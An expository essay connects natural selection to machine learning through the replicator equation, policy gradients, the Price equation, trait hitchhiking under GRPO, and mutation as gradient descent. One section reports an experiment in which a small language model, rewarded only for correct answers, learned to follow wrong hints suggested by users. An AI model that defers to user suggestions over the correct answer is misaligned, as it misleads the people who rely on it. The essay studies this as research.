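An action's probability enters the policy gradient twice. A learner rarely tries a rare action, so it rarely raises that action's score. When the score does rise, softmax multiplies the effect by the action's small probability. Only the first effect slows a Cross learner, because its rule changes the probability directly. If it draws a rare action and earns the full reward, that action's probability rises by nearly the whole step size.

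A larger learning rate does not help much, because it speeds up every action equally and the rare action still lags behind the common ones. Under the replicator equation, the best action's probability had three times the proportional growth rate of the middle action's. Under the policy gradient, the middle action's probability grows at 12.5% per unit of time and the best action's at only 1.2%. The learner therefore moves almost all its probability to the middle action before shifting it to the best one.

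If there are only two actions, and the better one starts at 1% and earns 1 more than the other, the replicator equation takes 4.6 units of time to bring it to 50%. The softmax policy gradient takes about 54. The policy gradient is about fifty times slower at the start, but the gap narrows as the better action becomes more common, so it takes about twelve times as long overall.

The policy gradient also treats equally good actions differently. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed a language model as a mixture of several fixed policies, with softmax scores that set how often the model uses each one. They proved that, under exact and continuous gradient steps, policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. But if two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common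 becomes increasingly common relative to the other. Under the replicator equation, their ratio would stay constant.

Both rules thus concentrate on the highest-reward options if rewards are fixed and training lasts long enough. They differ in how the probabilities change along the way, how long a rare but excellent action takes to become common, and which of several equally good actions remain. Garrido-Merchán lists the softmax policy gradient as the reinforcement-learning counterpart of multiplicative weights, which is reasonable as a rough guide, but the two rules are not the same. The simplified GRPO update for "17 × 24", with a separate score for each answer, is a sampled softmax policy gradient, so it does not follow the replicator equation either.

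### The natural gradient restores the match

A gradient step makes the small change that would raise the average reward most, and which change that is depends on how we measure its size. The ordinary gradient uses the change in the scores, whereas the *natural gradient* uses the change in the probabilities. To measure that change, we square the change in each probability, divide by the current probability and add up the results. For small changes, this sum is about twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By this measure, raising an action's probability from 1% to 2% is fifty times as big a change as raising it from 50% to 51%.

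We can now find the best change of a given size. At the best point, shifting a little more probability to any action must bring the same benefit for the same extra cost, or the learner could do better by moving effort from one action to another. That makes each change proportional to:

probability × (reward − a constant)

The probabilities must still add up to one, so their changes must add up to zero, and the constant must therefore equal the average reward. The result is the replicator equation. Selection with fixed fitnesses thus moves a population in the direction of steepest improvement, if we measure distance this way.

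The natural gradient changes each action's score by its advantage, without multiplying by the action's probability. Softmax then multiplies by that probability once when it converts the score changes into probability changes. In the example, the best action's probability therefore grows at a rate of 0.01 × 0.745, or 0.00745, as the replicator equation requires.

In 2019, Hennes and colleagues turned this difference into a training method called *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, or NeuRD. It changes one line of the standard policy-gradient algorithm so that the update skips the softmax step. They were interested in games, where a bad move can become good when the opponent changes, so a learner needs to be able to revive actions it has nearly abandoned.

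In one example, Hennes and colleagues used matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured *regret*, the gap between the learner's total reward and what the best single action would have earned over the whole game. Hedge's regret stayed nearly constant as the game got longer, while the policy gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the best step size for each length. When they added a third action that always lost, the policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. By the time the opponent switched, tails had become so improbable that its score could rise only slowly.

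They then trained small neural networks on two simplified forms of poker and on Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards. In runs where they periodically reversed the sign of all the rewards, the networks had to unlearn what they had just learned. In all three games, NeuRD approached equilibrium faster and ended closer to it than the softmax policy gradient did. These tests favour a method that can revive discarded actions, so they do not show that NeuRD would do better on a task whose rewards never change. DeepMind later used the NeuRD update in DeepNash, a program that learned the board game Stratego.

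Even NeuRD follows the replicator equation exactly only if each action has its own score. In a network, all the actions share the weights that produce their scores, and NeuRD applies the natural gradient to the scores but the ordinary gradient to the weights.

### How fast the average reward rises

The replicator equation also determines how quickly a learner improves. If each action's reward is fixed, the average reward changes only because the probabilities do. We multiply each action's reward by the rate of change of its probability and add up the results:

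rate of change of average reward = sum of reward × probability × (reward − average reward)

The right-hand side is the variance of reward under the current policy. In the three-action example, it is 1 × 0.00745 + 0.5 × 0.12005, or 0.0675. Starting from the same policy, the softmax policy gradient raises the average reward at a rate of only 0.031.

This is a simple case of what the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher called the *fundamental theorem of natural selection*. Fisher stated in 1930 that the rate at which an organism's fitness increases equals its genetic variance in fitness at that time. A version for whole generations holds in the insect example. In the first generation, the number of offspring has an average of 2.1 and a variance of 0.09. Dividing the variance by the average gives 0.043, which is exactly how much the average rises, from 2.100 to 2.143.

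For a learner, the result has several conditions:

- The policy must follow the replicator equation. A Cross learner satisfies this only on average, and any single draw can lower its average reward.
- Each action's expected reward must stay fixed. If rewards shift as the policy changes, or as other players learn, a further term appears and can make the average fall.
- The variance is between the actions' expected rewards. Luck that makes the same action pay 0 on one occasion and 1 on another adds to the noise but not to the rate of improvement.
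- Nothing else may change the probabilities. Exploration or mutation that keeps bringing back poor actions holds the average down.

In sexual populations, Fisher's own theorem is further restricted to the part of the variance that comes from the average effects of individual genes, because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes that work well together.

When a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the variance of the reward is p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the model is right. Under the replicator equation, accuracy then follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly when nearly every answer is wrong, fastest at 50%, and slowly again near 100%. At 1% accuracy the rate is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its maximum. Learning from rare successes therefore still starts slowly, but the delay is much shorter than under the softmax policy gradient.

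### A swarm of bees as one learner

So far a single learner has behaved like a population, but the equivalence also works in the other direction. A population can behave as one reinforcement learner even if its members do not learn from rewards.

Honeybees looking for a new home send out scouts. A scout returning from a site performs a waggle dance that shows other bees where the site is, and it dances more often for a better site. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues, 2024) analyses a model in which each bee adopts the site in the first dance it sees. The bee does not compare sites and need not know how good the advertised one is.

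The chance that a bee adopts a given site is that site's share of all the dancing, so the next share of bees favouring the site is:

present share × quality ÷ average quality

This is again the rule for the insects' shares, with dances in place of offspring. Soma and colleagues show that it is also the average update of a learning rule they call Maynard-Cross Learning, which is Cross's rule with each reward divided by the current average reward. The division changes the speed of learning but not the path, because it scales every option's update by the same factor. The swarm's shares correspond to the policy, and each scout's visit corresponds to one trial of one action.

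A related result covers animals or people who do notice others' success. Suppose each member of a large population picks another at random and copies its behaviour with a probability equal to the other's payoff. The population then follows the replicator equation itself, and its average behaviour changes in the same way as an ordinary Cross learner's expected behaviour.

Both results assume an infinite population, which removes chance. In simulations with ten sites and noisy estimates of their quality, Soma and colleagues found that 500 scouts were enough to follow the equation closely and settle on the best site, while very small groups often settled on a worse one. A real swarm of 10,000 bees uses roughly 200 to 500 scouts, but Soma and colleagues chose their simulation settings fairly arbitrarily, so the match means little. Each scout's influence on the swarm is one divided by the number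 of scouts, so a large swarm averages many small updates from parallel trials, a method programmers would recognize.

The title calls the swarm "a single reinforcement learning agent", which is a fair description of how its shares change. The proof applies to a simplified model of bees choosing among fixed options, with no sequence of decisions and no memory beyond the shares.

### Do genes play a game by multiplicative weights?

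Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, even successful ones, so we cannot treat whole genotypes as types that copy themselves. In 2014 Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani proposed treating each gene as a separate player in a game instead.

A gene's possible actions are its *alleles*, the versions of it in the population, and its policy is their frequencies. All the genes receive the same payoff, the fitness of the organism they build together. Chastain and colleagues showed that, under weak selection, the standard equations of population genetics are the same as those for genes playing this game by multiplicative weights. (They used the form of the rule that multiplies by 1 + ηr, which is nearly equal to e^(ηr) when the step is small.) Selection is weak when genotypes differ only slightly in fitness. Sexual mixing then breaks up combinations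 of alleles faster than selection can assemble them, so one can treat the alleles of different genes as statistically independent.

Suppose allele A of one gene has a frequency of 20% and allele B of another has a frequency of 50%. Organisms with both have a fitness of 1.02, and all others 1. If the alleles are independent, half of A's carriers also have B, so the average fitness of A's carriers is 1.01. The population's average is 1.002, because one organism in ten has both alleles. A's frequency therefore rises to 20% × 1.01 ÷ 1.002, or 20.16%. The new frequencies of each gene's alleles can be calculated from their current frequencies and average fitnesses, without any other information about the rest of the genotype.

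At each step, multiplicative weights chooses the probabilities that maximize total past reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread. Chastain and colleagues suggested that evolution with sex makes the same trade-off between fitness and diversity, and thought this might explain why populations stay diverse.

In a commentary in the same journal, the evolutionary biologists Nick Barton, Sebastian Novak and Tiago Paixão placed the result among the diverse forms of selection that biology and computer science share. The equation for allele frequencies was already standard in population genetics. What was new was the link to an algorithm with known properties, and the consequences of that link. The entropy bonus does little to explain lasting diversity, because it has a fixed maximum, while differences in total past reward keep growing as long as one allele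 does better than another. An allele that keeps doing better than the others eventually takes over, as it would in an asexual population.

In 2015, Reshef Meir and David Parkes found that the assumption of independent alleles conflicts with the dynamics it is meant to describe. In the example above, 10.18% of the organisms have both A and B after one round of selection, compared with 10.10% if the alleles were still independent. Sexual mixing removes at most half of this excess in one generation, and selection then adds to it again. The error is small but nonzero when selection is weak.

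Meir and Parkes also showed that the main result holds without either assumption. An allele's next frequency always equals its present frequency times the average fitness of its carriers, divided by the population's average fitness. This is a multiplicative-weights update whether selection is weak or strong, as long as the average is taken over the genotypes that exist in the population. The genes are then no longer independent players, because an allele's payoff depends on which other alleles it tends to occur with. Meir and Parkes concluded, contrary to the earlier claim about diversity, that the equivalence implies nothing about a population's distribution beyond what follows from its convergence.

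## What does the Price equation say about training?

The Price equation is less restrictive than the replicator equation. It gives the change in the average of any trait from the old and new probabilities, whatever caused them to differ. It therefore holds for Cross's rule, multiplicative weights, GRPO and any other method that moves probability among outputs.

### Deriving the equation

Let p be an output's probability before an update and p′ its probability afterwards. Its relative fitness w is p′ ÷ p, so p′ = pw. Let s be the output's score on some trait before the update and s′ its score afterwards. The average level of the trait is the sum of p × s over all outputs, and it changes as follows:

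1. change in average = sum of p′s′ − sum of ps
2. = sum of pws′ − sum of ps, because p′ = pw
3. = sum of pws − sum of ps + sum of pw(s′ − s), because s′ = s + (s′ − s)
4. = covariance of w and s + average of w(s′ − s)

The last line uses the definition of covariance, which is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The average of relative fitness w is one, so the covariance of w and s is the average of ws minus the average of s. All these averages use the old probabilities.

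The covariance is the *selection* term, which is positive when outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The other term, *transmission*, accounts for changes in the scores themselves.

The derivation assumes only that every output with nonzero probability after the update also had nonzero probability before it, since otherwise w would involve dividing by zero. A softmax policy satisfies this because it gives every output a nonzero probability. Real populations can violate it when immigrants arrive. Lagatta (2022), in *The Mathematics of Evolution*, recounts that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith added a third term for members of the later population who have no parents in the earlier one.

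Suppose a model has four equally likely outputs, and the first and third have the trait:

| Output | Probability before | Relative fitness | Probability after | Trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1.6 | 40% | 1 |
| B | 25% | 1.2 | 30% | 0 |
| C | 25% | 0.8 | 20% | 1 |
| D | 25% | 0.4 | 10% | 0 |

The trait's average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The average of ws is (1.6 + 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0.6, and subtracting the product of the averages of w and s, 1 × 0.5, leaves a covariance of 0.1, which accounts for the whole change. Output C lost probability despite having the trait, but A gained more than C lost.

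Now suppose the trait is something inside the network, and the update also lowers A's score from 1 to 0.7. Selection still contributes +0.1. Transmission contributes 0.25 × 1.6 × (−0.3) = −0.12, so the average falls to 0.48 even though outputs with the trait became more common. Mutation can also make the transmission term negative in a population. If one in ten offspring of the dark insects were pale, selection would still add 4.3 percentage points to the dark share in the first generation, but transmission would subtract 1.4 points.

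The multiplication example shows how a trait can spread even when the reward doesn't measure it. Two of the four possible answers, 408 and 418, begin with a 4. Only 408 earned a reward, and 418 lost probability, but the share of answers beginning with a 4 rose from 50% to about 60%.

The selection term, a covariance, also equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line for relative fitness against the trait, times the variance of the trait. In the four-output example, outputs with the trait have an average relative fitness of 1.2 and the others 0.8, so the slope is 0.4. The variance of the trait is 0.25, so the selection term is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

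### Frank's law of force and metric

The evolutionary biologist Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from this product and argues that one law covers natural selection, Bayesian updating and most of the algorithms that train neural networks:

change in parameters = metric × force + bias + noise

The *force* is usually the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The *metric* sets how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. *Bias* covers other systematic changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and *noise* covers random changes that average to zero. In a population, the parameters are traits, the force is the slope of fitness, the metric is the variance (the covariance matrix, for several traits), and the bias is Price's transmission term.

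If a single parameter has a best value of 3, and performance falls by twice the square of the distance from 3, then the slope at a value of 1 is 8. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a fixed step size, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter moves by 0.8. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which is 4, so the parameter moves by 2, to its best value. If a population averaged 1, with a variance of 0.01 and a slope of relative fitness of 8, its average would move by 0.08.

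| Method | Metric | Force | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of the traits | Slope of fitness on the traits | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Newton's method | Inverse of the curvature | Gradient | None |
| Stochastic gradient descent | Step size, equal in all directions | Gradient estimated from a sample of data | None |
| Gradient descent with momentum | Step size, equal in all directions | Gradient | A running average of past gradients |
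| Adam | Step size divided by the recent size of each parameter's gradient | Gradient | A running average of past gradients, rescaled by the metric |

Stochastic gradient descent is also noisy, because each sample of data gives a slightly different gradient. Adam is one of the most widely used methods for training neural networks.

Natural selection in this table acts on a population, while the other four methods change a single set of parameters. To connect them, Frank imagines a population of parameter vectors clustered ever more tightly around its average. Over a small enough region, a smooth performance surface is nearly linear, so the regression slope becomes the ordinary gradient. But the variance also approaches zero, which would stop the average from moving. Frank therefore replaces the variance with another metric, such as a step size or Newton's inverse curvature. The argument is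 that the average's movement depends only on the terms of the law, so once the metric and the force are known, the frequencies of individual types add no information about it.

A metric need not describe a population. If we apply the Price equation to a population of one network, the network's share is 100% before and after the update and its relative fitness is 1. The covariance term, which represents selection, is therefore zero, and the whole gradient step falls in the transmission term. In Frank's law, the same step appears as force times metric, the term that represents selection in a population, only because a chosen metric has replaced the variance.

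The remaining form of the law is also compatible with every possible update. Any step that goes even slightly uphill equals the gradient times some valid metric, and the bias term can account for any other step. Nor does the law require competing variants. Frank makes a similar point, calling the law "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts" and saying its value lies in the connections it reveals.

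Some of those connections are useful, since the table makes it easy to see how Adam differs from plain gradient descent. But the metrics behave quite differently. Strong selection uses up the variation it depends on, so a population evolves more slowly until mutation or some other process restores the variance. A fixed step size doesn't shrink as training proceeds. Adam's metric shortens steps where recent gradients have been large or noisy, which has no direct relation to how much a population varies. The closest matches in machine learning are methods that maintain real populations, such as CMA-ES, which samples trial parameter vectors around its current best guess and adjusts their spread so that it does not collapse.

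### A model's answers as the population

Soubki and colleagues treat each prompt-answer pair as a member of the population, so their selection term can be nonzero. For any trait that can be read off the text, the transmission term is zero, because a given text has the same trait value whichever version of the model produced it. For these traits, a GRPO step is therefore entirely selection, whereas it would be entirely transmission if the population were a single network.

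How the Price equation splits a change always depends on how we match the members of the two populations. In *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation*, Frank gives the example of a planner who studies how people travel. If the planner compares the share of train travellers at two dates, a rise is a change in frequencies. If the planner instead matches each person to their mother, part of that rise can appear as a difference between mothers and children, which is transmission.

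Soubki and colleagues use the Price equation to study what they call *trait hitchhiking*. A trait hitchhikes if training moves probability among answers in a way that makes the trait more or less common, although the reward does not explicitly target it. They compare this with the silver foxes that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding in 1959. Belyaev selected only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

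Formally, they call an untargeted trait a hitchhiker if its average selection term over a period of training is nonzero. Almost every trait would meet this definition by chance, so what matters in practice is how large the term is and whether it keeps the same sign.

Soubki and colleagues' first experiment used a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined how likely it was to earn a reward. Some answers also had a trait that had no effect on reward, which the researchers made more common among good answers in some versions and among bad answers in others. They then ran 2,000 GRPO updates.

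The rewards were the same in every version, but the trait spread when it was associated with quality and declined when it was associated with a lack of quality. The Price equation necessarily reproduced each curve, because the trait scores were fixed and the policy was small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Applying the equation to samples was a more informative test. With at least 64 sampled answers per update, the estimated total change was within about 0.005 of the true change at the end of training. With fewer samples, the error was as large as 0.024.

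### Learning to follow a user's hints

The second experiment used a real language model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Soubki and colleagues gave it arithmetic questions with four possible answers, such as (36 + 22) × 6, and added a hint in which a user suggested one of the options. The model earned a reward for the correct answer, whether or not the user had suggested it. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run, and other runs had no hints. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, and each update used 16 new questions with eight responses to each.

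To measure how much hints influenced the model, the researchers wrote two versions of each of 512 test questions, with a different wrong hint in each. They measured how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose that option when the hint suggested the other one. The result is 0 if hints have no effect and 1 if the model always copies them.

Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. In the 10%, 25% and no-hint conditions, hints had almost no effect at the end. This is expected, because copying a hint beats random guessing among four options only if hints are right more than 25% of the time.

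For each update, the researchers sampled responses from the old model and calculated how probable the same responses were under the new one. This gave the relative fitnesses, and their covariance with the trait gave the estimated change. The sum of these estimates over the 100 updates differed from the final change in the influence of hints by less than 0.033 in every condition, averaged over the three runs. The small error shows that sampling can be accurate enough to track a trait through a whole training run. It does not test the equation, which would hold even if the model had learned to do the opposite of what users suggested.

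Copying a reliable hint also differs from the floppy ears of Belyaev's foxes, because it earns the model a reward, whereas Belyaev did not select foxes for their ears. The reward rule does not refer to hints, but copying a reliable one is a way to satisfy it. The covariance in the Price equation is the same whether a trait causes success or merely accompanies it, so distinguishing the two requires a separate experiment. Soubki and colleagues varied the reliability of the hints and showed that the training conditions caused the copying.

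### Features inside the network

In the third experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and tracked traits inside the network. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active only some of the time. An answer's score on a feature was that feature's highest activation anywhere in the answer.

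Before training, they chose five features that were most active in correct answers, five that were most active in wrong ones, and five with almost no relation to correctness. They measured all 15 at layer 12 of the model's 24 (numbered from 0).

Internal scores can change even when the text stays the same, because training alters the network that processes it. To prevent this, the researchers froze layers 0 to 12 and trained only the later ones. Activity at layer 12 depends only on the text and the frozen layers, so an update could not change the score of a given answer. The transmission term was therefore zero, and the features' average levels could change only because the model gave different answers.

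Over 20 updates, the share of correct answers in the training batches rose from about 16% to 63%. Features associated with correct answers generally became more active and those associated with wrong answers less active, mostly in the first three to five updates. The unrelated features changed little. Across the ten features associated with correctness, the Price equation's estimates of the change at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with changes measured on separate samples. The slope was 1.02, where 1 would mean that the estimates were neither too large nor too small on average.

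The equation guarantees close agreement if the samples are large enough. The researchers also found that a feature's correlation with correctness before training indicated which way the feature moved later, which the equation does not guarantee. This finding covers only ten features, which they picked for their unusually strong correlations.

They then repeated the experiment with all the layers free to change. Transmission was on average 55% as large as the observed change for the five features associated with correct answers, but only 2% as large for the five associated with wrong answers.

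One feature, number 27505, became less active over the first three updates, even though it was associated with correct answers. The researchers separated the causes with three measurements:

- the old model's answers, scored with the old model
- the new model's answers, scored with the old model
- the new model's answers, scored with the new model

The difference between the first two is selection, and the difference between the last two is transmission. In all three training runs, selection raised the feature's level by about 0.10 while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. The model gave more of the answers in which this feature had been active, but the feature now responded less strongly to the same text.

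These direct measurements were a check on earlier estimates from probability ratios, which were unreliable over this interval because the model changed so much in three updates. A few answers with very large ratios dominated the calculation, so 512 samples carried about as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones. The estimates for feature 27505 were still close to the direct measurements, but for one of the unrelated features, the estimate of selection in one run had the wrong sign.

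### Does an identity explain anything?

Biologists have argued for years about how much one can learn from an equation that is always true. Lagatta recounts that Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield dismissed the Price equation as a tautology, and that Frank considered its generality a strength.

Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, objects more specifically that the regression form of the Price equation can balance exactly without describing how a trait affects fitness. The paper simulated two populations in which each individual had a genetic trait with a value between 0 and 1. Expected offspring were 1 plus the trait value in the first population and 1 plus its square in the second. The equation balanced exactly for both, and the straight lines it fitted had almost the same slope, 0.982 and 0.984. Only the first slope described how the trait affected fitness, because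 fitness in the second population followed a curve.

If each population occupied only the lower half of the trait's range, evenly spread, the first slope would still be about 1, but the second would fall to about 0.5. Frank calls such a slope the force. The force can therefore change when the population moves, even if the relation between trait and fitness stays the same.

Price later made a similar complaint. According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton in 1973 that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population.

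An identity can also make chance look like a cause. *The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) gives an example with a population of two. One member carries a gene and has two offspring, and the other lacks the gene and has none. The equation gives a slope of 2, but with only two individuals this is no evidence that the gene affects fitness. Small groups in GRPO raise the same problem. The model never sampled the answer 308, so a trait found only in that answer would have a selection term of zero by chance.

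Van Veelen proposes first using ordinary statistics to work out how fitness depends on the trait, then using a version of the Price equation that fits that relationship. The equation has many versions, and all of them are identities, so being an identity is no reason to prefer one. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on this work, points out that even the improved method does not predict the outcome of selection, which the user has to supply in advance.

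Soubki and colleagues accept the same limit. They call the equation an accounting mechanism, and calculating its terms requires the model that training has already produced. To forecast a trait, one needs a further assumption about how the current policy and rewards determine the next set of probabilities. The choice of assumption can even reverse the forecast, as in this example:

| Output | Trait | Probability | Reward | Rate under the replicator equation | Rate under the softmax policy gradient |
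|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10% | 1.0 | +0.067 | +0.009 |
| B | No | 50% | 0.3 | −0.015 | +0.003 |
| C | Yes | 40% | 0.2 | −0.052 | −0.012 |

The trait has a positive covariance with reward. It spreads at a rate of 0.015 under the replicator equation but declines at a rate of 0.003 under the softmax policy gradient, because A is rare and gains probability slowly. The Price equation holds in both cases. Its selection term is the trait's covariance with relative fitness, which can differ in sign from the trait's covariance with reward.

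Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, defends the equation as a general theory of selection and agrees that prediction is not its main use. For someone training a model, the best defence is that the split shows what to measure. That helps less when the trait is visible in the text, because selection then accounts for the whole change, and it is easier to find the total by counting the trait in fresh samples from the new model. The covariance still shows which answers are responsible. In the four-output example, A raised the trait's average by 0.15 and C lowered it by 0.05.

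The case for separating selection from transmission is stronger when the trait is internal. Training encouraged the answers in which feature 27505 was active, but someone who saw only the feature's falling average might conclude that training was discouraging them. The two causes also call for different responses. If selection is spreading an unwanted trait, Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for it from the reward, though they have not tested this. If transmission is responsible, the network may have begun to represent the same concept differently, so the first step is to check whether the feature still measures what it did before. Freezing the early layers avoids this problem, but Soubki and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impractical in realistic training.

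## Do blind mutations follow the gradient?

The Price equation describes how a population changed, but not where its new variants came from. In living things they come from mutation, which is blind to what would improve fitness, whereas a policy-gradient step uses the slope of the average reward with respect to every parameter. Small mutations still move a lineage along the gradient on average, if selection keeps more of the helpful ones than the harmful ones. A single mutation follows the gradient only loosely, and more loosely as the number of parameters grows.

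### A proof for one network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a single neural network, without any population. They worked with *loss*, a quantity that training tries to lower, so it acts like reward with the sign reversed. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Add a small random number to every parameter at once. The numbers come from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.
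2. Measure how much the loss changed.
3. If the loss did not rise, keep the mutation. If it rose, keep the mutation with probability e^(−β × rise), and otherwise restore the old parameters.

The number β sets how strict selection is. When β is zero, the network keeps every mutation, and as β grows, the network keeps fewer harmful ones.

If the network kept every mutation, the average change would be zero, because each mutation is as likely as its exact reverse. Selection removes some of the mutations that raise the loss. When σ is small, the chance of rejecting one of these is about β times the rise, and the rise is the slope times the distance moved uphill. The missing mutations therefore all point uphill, and the mutations that remain point downhill on average:

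average change per attempt = −(βσ²/2) × slope of the loss

Here, mutation and selection perform gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The σ² appears because the size of a mutation affects both the distance moved and the chance of rejection. The factor of one half appears because only half of all mutations go uphill.

For the full proof, Whitelam and colleagues write an equation for how the probability of each possible set of parameters changes over time, then assume that σ is small and drop all terms beyond σ². This leaves the downhill drift described above and a random spread with a variance of σ² per parameter per attempt. Physicists found the same correspondence in the 1990s for a particle that moves at random in a force field.

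Suppose the slope stays at 1, σ is 0.01 and β is 10. The drift is then 0.0005 per attempt, a twentieth of σ. After 400 attempts, the drift and the random spread are both about 0.2. After 40,000 attempts, the drift is about 20 and the spread is only about 2, because drift grows in proportion to the number of attempts and spread grows with the square root of that number.

If the network instead keeps only mutations that do not raise the loss, half of all mutations survive. These mutations move it downhill by 0.80σ on average, so the drift is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, per attempted mutation. This drift is the same on gentle and steep slopes, which corresponds to gradient descent with the gradient divided by its length.

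Both results are exact only for vanishingly small mutations, so the researchers also ran simulations. They trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, keeping only mutations that did not raise the loss. After ten million mutations, the average of 1,000 runs had nearly the same weights as gradient descent had after a million steps, though the largest weights differed somewhat. The average of 100 runs also matched gradient descent in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. When the researchers accepted some harmful mutations, single runs looked little like the gradient-descent path, and only the average over many runs followed it. The match no longer held when mutations were much larger.

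The equivalence is between averages over many runs, but training normally consists of one run, so the result is weaker than it sounds. Whitelam and colleagues also exclude more elaborate evolutionary methods, in which networks exchange information or mutations change a network's layout. These methods do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

### From one network to a breeding population

Suppose a cell divides into an exact copy and a mutant, and only one line survives. Suppose also that the genome is a list of continuous numbers, that a fixed function scores each genome, and that the mutant's chance of surviving depends only on how far its score exceeds the copy's. If mutations are very small and equally likely in every direction, the average successful mutation points along the gradient of the score.

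Blind mutations follow the gradient on average because they are distributed symmetrically. For every mutation, there is an equally common one that goes just as far uphill but the opposite way sideways. Both are equally likely to be selected, so their sideways movements cancel. An uphill mutation is selected more often than its exact reverse, which leaves a net movement uphill.

| Assumption | How real populations differ |
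|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed score | Fitness changes with the environment and with other organisms |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA is a string of discrete letters, and its length can change |
| Mutations are equally likely in all directions | Some mutations are more common than others, which biases the average step |
| Mutations are infinitesimal | Some mutations have large effects |
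| One parent competes with one mutant, without exchange of genes | Many mutations spread at once, and many species reproduce sexually |

The last assumption can be relaxed in two ways. If mutations are rare, each one spreads to the whole population or disappears before the next arises. The chance of winning is then the chance of spreading to everyone, and the argument only requires that this chance rise with the advantage, as it does in Haldane's estimate of 2s. Alternatively, many mutations can spread at once if the population exchanges genes so freely that each mutation eventually reaches every member or none. The mutations' effects must also be too small to change one another's chances, and the population must not split into species.

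These assumptions support the claim that selection climbs a gradient on average, but its noise differs from that of stochastic gradient descent, which comes from the small sample of data (the mini-batch) used for each step. Suppose two weights have an average slope of zero, but every training example pushes both up or both down. Mini-batch training then always moves them in the same direction, whereas symmetric mutation moves them independently. Exposing each generation to a random sample of environments, as each training step uses a random sample of data, could restore some of this correlation, but mutation would still add independent noise.

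The step size can differ too. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a constant, while in the evolutionary version the step depends on how the chance of winning varies with the advantage. If it varies smoothly, very small mutations do give a constant learning rate, but if the slightest advantage guarantees victory, the steepness of the slope has no effect. Popular training methods such as Adam also rescale their steps, so this difference need not rule out the comparison. But if any rescaling is acceptable, the equivalence is easy to satisfy. Close to a given point, only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any search that compares nearby points without favouring a direction will follow it on average.

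"Fitness" in this argument also has an unusual meaning, an underlying score that makes winning more likely. This is closer to the older sense of being well suited to an environment than to a count of offspring. In the comparison with training, the score corresponds to reward, not relative fitness.

### How far uphill does one mutation go?

The *cosine* between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a network with N parameters, a mutation has a total length of about σ√N. Improving mutations move 0.80σ along the gradient on average, so their average cosine with the gradient is about 0.80 ÷ √N, or √(2/(πN)).

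| Parameters | Average cosine of an improving mutation |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.084 |
| 7,489 | 0.009 |
| 1 billion | 0.000025 |

With a billion parameters, a small step along the gradient would improve the reward about 40,000 times as much as a typical improving mutation of the same length. Longer mutations do not close this gap, because the reward surface is curved and moving far perpendicular to the gradient usually lowers the reward. *Hyper-ES* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where almost every mutation is close to 90° from the useful direction. It searches a much smaller space built from directions already known to reduce the loss, which makes the variation less blind.

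The sum of many improving mutations follows the gradient more closely than a single one does, because the uphill parts add up while the sideways parts partly cancel. If the gradient stays the same, the sum of n improving mutations has a cosine with the gradient of roughly √(2n/(πN)), where N is the number of parameters and n is much smaller than N. It takes about N improving mutations before their sum points mainly uphill.

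### Averaging many mutations

*Evolution strategies* are a family of search methods that date from the 1960s. The original version compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. Modern versions average many mutations at each step:

1. Make n copies of the network and add a different random mutation to each.
2. Measure the reward of each copy.
3. Turn each copy's reward into a normalized score, as GRPO does for answers.
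4. Multiply each mutation by its copy's score and average the results.
5. Move the original network by a multiple α of that average, and discard the copies.

If a mutation of +0.3 scores above average and a mutation of −0.1 scores below average, both push the parameter up, because a below-average score counts as negative and reverses the direction of the second mutation. GRPO compares several answers from one network, whereas evolution strategies compare several networks.

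The update is also a selection term in Price's sense. In recent work on language models α is usually half of σ. Each update then equals the covariance between the copies' parameters and their relative fitness, if a copy's relative fitness is 1 plus half its normalized score. (A score below −2 would make this negative, which is impossible for an organism.)

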